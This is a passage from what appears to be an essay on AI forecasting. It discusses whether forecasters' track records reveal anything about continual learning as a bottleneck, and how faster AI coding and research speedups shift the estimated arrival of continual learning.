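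Todd sorted forecasters into groups such as superforecasters, experts and company leaders, not by their views on continual learning. The scores therefore can't show whether those who considered it essential did worse than those who expected workarounds. Mathematics, short software tasks and revenue also don't test the question well, because AI can improve on all three with frozen weights.

Employment is a better test, since replacing most workers would require AI to learn their jobs somehow. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and they were right. The small effect is consistent with AI still being unable to learn on the job, but also with companies being slow to adopt it.

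These results are still a reason to move E earlier, because forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would gain abilities without continual learning. AI also starts helping with the research sooner, so C moves earlier too, but by less. If AI coders arrive a year earlier, continual learning arrives about ten months earlier if they make research five times as fast, but only five months earlier if they make it 1.7 times as fast. The faster other abilities improve, the longer the lack of continual learning delays the milestones that need it.
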